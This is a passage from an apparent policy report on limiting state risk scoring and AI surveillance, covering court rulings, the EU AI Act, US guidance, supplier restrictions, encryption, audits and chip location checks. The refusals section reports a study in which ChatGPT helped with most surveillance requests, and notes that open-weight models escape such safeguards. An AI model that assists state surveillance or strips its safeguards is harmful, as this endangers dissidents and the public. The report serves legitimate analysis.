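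According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the judges accepted that detecting fraud was a "pressing social need". But the convention also requires a fair balance between that need and people's privacy, and the court held that a state has a special responsibility for this balance when it introduces new technology. The Hague District Court's summary of the judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, gives SyRI's main fault as being "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators. The court declared that the law had no binding effect.

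The people who sued over SyRI won because nobody outside the government could check its flags, and they did not have to prove that the flags were wrong. ICE's risk score would probably have failed the same standard.

The government had argued that people could evade the system if they knew its indicators. This is a reasonable concern, but the government could have shown the model to the court or an independent auditor in confidence.

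The government did not appeal, so the ruling ended SyRI. Risk scoring could continue, because a more open system might pass the same test. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which critics call "Super SyRI", on data sharing between public bodies and some private ones.

### The German ruling on police data analysis

Hesse was the first German state to buy Gotham, the American company Palantir's program for searching many police databases at once. Its police used their version, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year under a state law. Hamburg had passed a similar law but not yet used it when Germany's highest court found both laws unconstitutional in February 2023.

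The court accepted that such analysis serves a legitimate purpose and can find evidence of serious crime that officers would otherwise miss. It objected that police could use the tool without strong enough grounds. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the analysis interferes with people's rights in two ways. It reuses data that police may have collected for another purpose, for example from a witness. It also creates new knowledge by linking records, and can come close to producing a full profile of a person. Innocent people may then come under suspicion because of how the software connects them to others.

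The court therefore tied the grounds police need to the power of the tool.

| What the law lets the tool do | Grounds the police need |
|---|---|
| Analyse almost any data by any method | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty or something of similar weight |
| Analyse data in ways that intrude less | An identifiable danger of a fairly serious crime, or weaker grounds if the threat is to something as weighty as life |
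| Find only what officers could find by hand, more slowly | It may be enough to respect the purpose for which police collected the data |
| Identify dangerous places without producing personal information | The same |

An identifiable danger exists, roughly, when known facts point to a particular kind of harm in the foreseeable future. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowed self-learning software, open searches for statistical oddities and forecasts of how dangerous a person is. The court judged the laws by what they permitted, so it applied the strictest standard even though some of this technology did not yet exist.

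This standard also makes flags more precise. Take the earlier example of ten real threats in a population of a million. Suppose known facts let police narrow their search to 1,000 people, including eight of the ten threats. A test that is 99 percent accurate would then flag about eight real threats and ten innocent people, so about 44 percent of its flags would be correct instead of 0.1 percent. Because the standard requires facts first, police would miss the two threats outside the group.

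The court struck down Hamburg's law immediately but let Hesse keep its law until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under temporary limits. Police in Hesse needed specific facts suggesting that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow and endanger life or the state. They had to justify each search in writing and could not use data from phone taps or informants.

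The ruling has not reduced the number of police forces that may use such tools. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes extensive new state and federal legislation since the ruling, and constitutional complaints are already pending against two of the new laws. In nearly three dozen earlier rulings on security agencies' data powers, the court had likewise asked for better laws rather than rejecting a tool outright. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach, 2026) reports that police in several states now use automated analysis and that draft laws would extend it to the federal police.

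The court explained in detail how legislators could make the tools less intrusive, especially by limiting the data fed into them. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have used so little of this advice. One likely reason is that police buy such software because it can search everything at once.

### The European ban on predicting a person's crimes

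The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the broadest ban on person-based prediction. Article 5(1)(d) forbids companies to sell, and police to use, AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Profiling here means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. The principle is that the state should judge people by what they have done. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the ban's scope.

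| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Predicting a person's crimes from a profile alone | Banned |
| Supporting an officer's assessment, based on verifiable facts linked to a crime | Allowed, but "high-risk" |
| Forecasting crime by area, without profiling individuals | Outside this ban |
| Predicting administrative offences | Outside this ban |
| Any use exclusively for national security | Outside the whole Act |

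The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". According to the European Commission's guidelines, a police force cannot escape the ban by adding a trivial fact, because any additional factor must be real, substantial and meaningful. The guidelines also require human assessment to be more than a formality. But *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding. It is unclear how a court would treat a list like Chicago's, which drew on arrests and left officers to decide whom to visit. An arrest is a verifiable fact, but an old arrest for one crime is weak evidence that someone will later commit a different one.

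The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so many of the IJOP's rules might not count as AI.

The ban also covers only predictions of crime, so it would not stop a government from predicting who will join a lawful march. A separate ban on "social scoring" might prevent that. It covers scores based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics over time, if the scores lead to bad treatment that is disproportionate or happens in an unrelated context. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a welfare agency that uses the nationality of a person's spouse to look for fraud. The score need only be a sufficiently important cause of the bad treatment, so having an official approve the decision is less likely to put a system outside this ban.

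The exemption for national security matters most for political repression, since governments often describe their opponents as a security threat. The Commission's guidelines on crime prediction do not define where law enforcement ends and national security begins. A system used for both must comply with the Act, but one that only an intelligence service uses need not.

### Enforcement and delay

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined, and the Future of Privacy Forum calls enforcement highly fragmented. No regulator seems to have publicly used the ban against a police force.

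Older legal duties have had more visible effects. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate people's risk of reoffending. An investigation found that it got the risk wrong in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it.

Police systems that the ban does not cover were supposed to meet strict duties as high-risk AI from August 2026, including tests of accuracy, good records and human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that German police analysis tools usually count as high-risk, so some of them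 could run for almost four more years without meeting these duties.

The official reason for the delay is that companies lack the technical standards they need to show compliance. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The missing standards are a real problem for companies, but the delay weakens the compromise behind Article 5(1)(d), which let police keep using predictions alongside human judgement because other safeguards would apply.

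### What a public buyer can demand

A government can also set conditions when it buys software. It can require an impact assessment, in which officials write down whom the tool will affect and what could go wrong. It can require a trial before full use, like the pilot that led Amsterdam to drop SlimmeCheck, which the city had developed itself. It can also demand audit rights, which let the buyer or an outside inspector examine the model. Seven years after Chicago's police began using their list, they did not have a copy of the algorithm behind it.

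The right to end a contract is less useful if officers cannot work without the product. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, argue that software such as Palantir's quickly becomes indispensable because it changes how the police work. It also removes bureaucratic hurdles that can be a safeguard, such as having to give another agency a reason when asking for a file. Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, therefore wants police to use open systems that outsiders can check. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, adds that a parliament cannot hold ministers to account for software it knows too little about.

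An audit meant to protect people from wrongful suspicion has to examine how often the system points officers towards innocent people. Euro Security reports that Bavaria asked the Fraunhofer Institute SIT to review the source code of its police analysis system, and that the institute found no hidden access points. This is useful evidence about whether the supplier could secretly take data, but not about wrongful suspicion.

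### American federal guidance in 2024 and 2025

In March 2024 the Biden administration told federal agencies to stop using AI that affected people's rights or safety unless it met minimum safeguards. The Trump administration replaced the guidance in April 2025 but kept parts of it, despite having criticized Biden's AI policy. Both versions cover risk assessments of individuals and crime forecasts by law enforcement.

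| | March 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Impact assessment and realistic testing | Impact assessment and testing |
| Unequal effects on different groups | Agencies must look for them and reduce them | No separate duty, but the assessment covers civil rights |
| People harmed by a decision | Notice, human review and often a way to opt out | Human review and appeal where appropriate |
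| Deadline | December 2024 | April 2026 |
| Who can waive the safeguards | The agency's own chief AI officer | The same |
| National security systems | Exempt | Exempt |

The waiver is the weakest point in both versions because the agency that wants the tool also decides whether the safeguards apply. Companion purchasing guidance tells agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor, and the 2025 version keeps this aim.

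In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a separate framework for national security agencies. It forbade them to use AI to profile or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, such as free speech. The word "solely" leaves a gap, as it does in the European ban, because an agency can usually give a second reason.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Because officials decide what counts as neutral, they could use a purchasing rule like this to pressure suppliers to favour the government's views.

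### Bans on named suppliers

A 2018 law barred US agencies from buying cameras and telecoms equipment from five Chinese companies, including Hikvision and Dahua. From August 2020 the government also stopped signing contracts with companies that used the equipment. Congress acted mainly out of fear of Chinese spying, not to protect Uyghurs. The ban keeps American public money away from companies that equip the police in Xinjiang, but agencies can still buy similar cameras from other companies.

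A 2023 order by President Biden dealt more directly with repression. It barred agencies from using commercial spyware that posed security risks or that foreign governments had used against activists and journalists. In September 2024 ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel. The White House paused the contract within weeks to check whether it complied with the order. ICE lifted the pause in August 2025, under Trump, although the order was still in force. The order delayed the contract by almost a year, but a new administration could interpret it differently.

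### When the seller sets the limits

Suppliers can also restrict what governments do with their products. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza and find grounds for arrests in the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier review had found no evidence of misuse, but after a new review the company cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services in September.

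Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed the project, partly because it does not normally look at its customers' data. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre, and it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official said Microsoft's decision did no damage to the army's operations. If so, the surveillance continued without Microsoft.

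In Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, by contrast, the customer removed the supplier. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused on 26 February. He formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March officials ordered its removal within 180 days. These dates come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

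The department said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Unlike a company, an elected government answers to voters and courts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law had not caught up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone, so a promise to stay within the law protects people less than it seems to. But Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered only Americans, so it would not have protected most of the people that foreign intelligence agencies watch.

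On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled, by two votes to one, that the department could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority held that officials had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to prevent it from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department can therefore keep removing Claude and bar its contractors from using it for defence work. In August a judge in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review.

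The appeals court did not decide whether the department may use AI for domestic surveillance. But the outcome makes it riskier for a supplier to insist on limits, since it can lose its own contract and also its work with the department's contractors. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within a day of the February deadline, so the department did not have to go without a language model. A supplier's refusal probably has most effect when no rival can offer something similar or all rivals insist on the same terms.

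### When the state makes its own rules

All of these limits depend on someone who can refuse the government and be obeyed. In the Netherlands and Germany, judges struck down laws and officials complied. Xinjiang had no such check, and in October 2018, well after the mass detentions had begun, the regional government revised its rules on extremism to authorise the "training centres". Russia had already left the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights when the court ruled for Nikolay Glukhin, who had protested in the Moscow metro.

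Democracies also leave gaps in oversight where abuse would be most dangerous. Sania and colleagues find that systems run centrally by the executive, especially in security agencies and armies, often escape formal oversight. ECNL's *How AI is powering transnational repression* (2026), from a European civil liberties group, criticises broad exemptions for national security. Agencies need some secrecy, because a published watch list would warn the people on it, but a judge or parliamentary committee with security clearance could still check the error rates.

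Even a weak rule can help if it produces records. Journalists and lawyers can compare an impact assessment or annual report with what officials do. Evans and Koulish needed years of requests and a lawsuit to obtain such material from ICE. Rules also last longer when the government can't change them alone. A new president replaced the 2024 federal guidance in about a year, but San Francisco's police needed a public vote to loosen the city's ordinance. German legislators can rewrite their police laws, but the constitutional court can strike down each new version.

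## Technical limits on scoring people: data, encryption, audits and refusals

Unlike court rulings, some technical limits work even when police don't comply, because police cannot search records that nobody kept or read messages they cannot decrypt. Audits and AI models that refuse requests are weaker limits because they depend on the cooperation of an agency or a company.

### Keeping less data

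On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police had no suspect, so on 14 June they applied for a warrant for data from Google's Location History, which recorded users' positions about every two minutes. Google gave them anonymised data on every phone it had recorded within 150 metres of the building in the hour around the robbery. After police narrowed the list, Google named three people, one of whom was later charged. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that obtaining such data is a search under the Constitution, but did not ban the practice.

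The same request for a public square could identify many of the people at a protest there. Macdonald (2026) notes in *Supreme Court limits police searches of phone location data* that location records also show where people live, work and worship, and whose phones travel together. A risk score for political activity could use all of this information.

Police applied for the warrant 25 days after the robbery. If Google had deleted location data after two weeks, it would have had none from that day to give them. Early deletion would therefore have protected a robber as well as any protesters, which is the main argument against it. The main argument for it is that data can outlast the government that collected it, and a later government may want to use it for something else.

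Between 2023 and 2025, according to Versus Texas' *Chatrie v United States*, a law firm's guide, Google moved the location records onto users' own phones and shortened the default period for keeping them. Police can no longer give Google a place and ask who was there. They can still seize and search a phone, but they have to know whose phone they want.

This protection depends on companies, and governments can overrule them. Since 2018, Russia has required telecoms companies to store the content of calls and messages for up to six months. Mobile networks also have to track each phone's approximate location to connect calls.

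Keeping databases apart limits what one search can reveal. The IJOP could combine petrol purchases, phone codes and police files because it linked them all to a national identity number. Austria instead gives each person a different number in each area of government, such as tax or health. Two agencies cannot match their files by comparing these numbers, though they may still be able to match them by name and birth date. A government determined to link everything could also change the system. No study seems to have measured whether early deletion or separate databases reduce repression.

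### What encryption leaves visible

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company that carries the message cannot read it, so it cannot give the text to the police, but it can still see other information.

| Who is looking | What they can usually see |
|---|---|
| Messaging company | Who contacted whom, and when |
| Mobile network | The phone's location, which services it connects to, when, and how much data it sends |
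| Anyone with the unlocked phone | The messages themselves |

Encryption can stop a language model from reading private messages, but it does little against a score based on contacts and movements. SKYNET ranked phones using records of contacts and movements, and the Xinjiang entry for Ms T listed her calls from abroad but not what anyone said. Encryption also doesn't protect public posts, or a group chat that an informer has joined.

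A messaging service can also hold less data about contacts. When American prosecutors demanded records from Signal, an encrypted messaging app, it could give them only the dates when an account was created and last connected.

Using encryption can attract suspicion, as it did in Xinjiang, where the IJOP's app listed WhatsApp among its suspicious "network tools". Such a flag becomes less useful to the police as more people use the same app. If every dissident uses it, they are 50 times as likely as other people to have it when 2 percent of others use it, but only 1.1 times as likely when 90 percent do, which makes the flag nearly useless. Dissidents are therefore safer with an app that encrypts everyone's messages by default than with a specialist one that few others use.

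### Testing scores and keeping honest logs

An agency that scores people can publish a test of the score's precision, meaning the share of flags that are correct. The test has to use the population the agency will score and the threshold it will apply, because precision changes with both. Auditors can estimate precision to within about five percentage points by checking 400 randomly chosen flags. Publishing the estimate would tell people almost nothing about how to evade the system, so the need to keep the model secret is a poor reason to withhold it.

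The auditors also need a way to check which flags are correct. They can check a welfare fraud flag by comparing the claim with bank records, but they have nothing comparable for predictions of future dissent, so the test may be impossible.

Auditors must also know what officials did with each flag. A tamper-evident log records this in a way that makes later changes detectable. The software gives each entry a short code, calculated from the entry and the code before it. If someone alters an old entry, the codes from that point on no longer match. An outside body that holds a copy of the latest code can detect the change even if the agency recalculates the codes to match. But the log cannot show whether an entry was true when an officer wrote it, or whether the officer left something out.

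### A random check for feedback loops

Police records can seem to confirm a forecast only because police went to the places it flagged, as in Ensign and colleagues' urn model. Auditors can test for this by sending officers to randomly chosen places, including ones the model did not flag.

Suppose software flags 100 of a city's 1,000 blocks. In one month, police make 1,900 visits to the flagged blocks and 100 to the rest. An auditor then adds 200 visits to randomly chosen blocks in each group.

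| | 100 flagged blocks | 900 other blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visits | 1,900 | 100 |
| Offences found on ordinary visits | 190 | 8 |
| Random visits | 200 | 200 |
| Offences found on random visits | 20 | 16 |

The forecast looks excellent in the ordinary records almost entirely because of where police went. In those records, flagged blocks account for 96 percent of offences, and each has about 210 times as many as the average unflagged block. On the random visits, officers find an offence 10 percent of the time in flagged blocks and 8 percent of the time elsewhere, a ratio of about 1.25. With so few visits, that small difference could be due to chance, but there are enough visits to rule out a difference anywhere near 210-fold.

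In this example, dividing the ordinary offences by the ordinary visits gives the same rates of 10 and 8 percent. In practice that shortcut can mislead, because officers may go to an unflagged block only when someone has reported trouble there. Random selection removes this problem. The officers also have to apply the same standards everywhere, which is easier if they don't know which blocks the software flagged.

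The results can then correct the model's data. Ensign and colleagues mention weighting each record in inverse proportion to how often police visit the area, instead of discarding records from heavily policed areas. If 90 percent of visits go to one area and 10 percent to another, a record from the second area counts nine times as much as one from the first. This keeps all the data, but a few chance discoveries in a rarely visited area can sway the forecast.

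Random checks work much less well for rare threats. Suppose a system has missed five dangerous people in a population of a million. Investigating 10,000 unflagged people at random would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding any of them, and would intrude on thousands of people nobody suspected. The method suits patrols, tax returns and benefit claims better than a search for terrorists or dissidents.

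### Why outsiders have to see the results

An agency can run all these checks and ignore the results, or use the checks to tighten its control. In Xinjiang, only the authorities could see the IJOP's records of officials' work, and they used those records to press officials to finish more investigations. A test showing low precision would also have changed little there, because officials had orders to detain people unless they could rule out suspicion.

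An independent auditor needs access to the original records and the freedom to publish its findings. It should also draw its own random sample of cases, because the agency could otherwise pick ones that make the system look good. The agency must also be able to supply the model, which Chicago's police could not do. Even a good audit only produces evidence, so a court, a legislature or voters must be able to make the agency act on it.

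### Models that refuse and accounts that companies close

Companies that run language models can train them to refuse harmful requests. A refusal works immediately and needs no cooperation from the police. But many parts of a surveillance system look like ordinary work. A shop and a secret police force may both want help connecting cameras to a database, and the model often has information about only that part of the project.

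*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), a study from Simon Fraser University in Canada, found that ChatGPT gave substantive help on 33 of 55 plain surveillance requests. Some of the requests were ordinary technical tasks, so not every answer was a failure. A different set of requests could also have produced a much higher or lower rate.

Companies can also monitor accounts, which lets them see a pattern across many requests that look harmless one by one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both found surveillance projects this way and closed the accounts, but their reports don't show how many they missed. A ban can come too late, as it did with Mali's surveillance platform.

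Such users are rare, so a company looking for them faces the same problem as a security service. Suppose 1,000 of its 500 million users work on repression, and its software catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest, or about 50,000 people. Fewer than 2 percent of its flags will be correct. Journalists and human rights researchers would probably be among those wrongly flagged, because they ask about surveillance too. Losing an account is far less serious than detention, but the company still needs people to review the flags. It must also be able to read its customers' conversations, which end-to-end encryption is designed to prevent.

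Open-weight models limit this approach further. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. The developer then sees no requests and has no account to close, and whoever runs the model can change how it behaves. Chinese police bureaus say they have installed DeepSeek models, which are open-weight. A developer could leave material on a dangerous subject out of a model's training, but surveillance mostly needs general skills such as translating and summarising. Removing those would make the model useless to everyone else.

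Refusals and bans can still deny a security service the best closed models and expose what it was trying to do. They matter less as open-weight models become good enough for the same work.

### Chips that report their location

Some American lawmakers want advanced AI chips to report their location, mainly to stop smuggling to China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that accurate location reports could support export controls, which are partly meant to limit surveillance.

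AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a way to check a chip's location by timing signals. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in Beijing. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. A late reply proves little, because an ordinary network fault could also cause one.

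CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that a system for tracking the chips is feasible at a "non-trivial cost". It would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it has significant shortcomings. CSET recommends following up the leads with physical inspections and having a certified third party run the servers.

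The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of showing whether they have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In mid-November Congress was still negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose between methods, including location signals and "periodic" inspections (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move the evidence before inspectors arrive.

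The chip industry's trade group called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its location tool. According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026), the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, and its records are used in Commerce Department audits.

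Critics worry that these checks could become a tool of surveillance or control. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location checks would confirm only a chip's approximate region and would not reveal what it was computing. This is a good answer for simple location checks, because the chips are in data centres, and a data centre's region reveals far less about anyone than a phone's location history does.

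The objection is stronger against chips that do more than report. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers chips that restrict themselves when they cannot confirm they are in a permitted place. Whoever runs the landmarks that confirm location could then disable a particular chip by ignoring its signals. The paper suggests making the signals anonymous, or having chips trust landmarks run by several states. Monitoring what chips compute would intrude further, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that authoritarian governments could abuse central control over computing. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia opposed any built-in means of disabling chips remotely.

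Location checks would probably hinder the training of large models more than they would hinder everyday police surveillance. By the earlier rough estimate, four A800 chips could process a day's messages from a million people. Those chips would fit in a suitcase, and a check that only reports location might reveal that they were missing but would not stop the police from using them.
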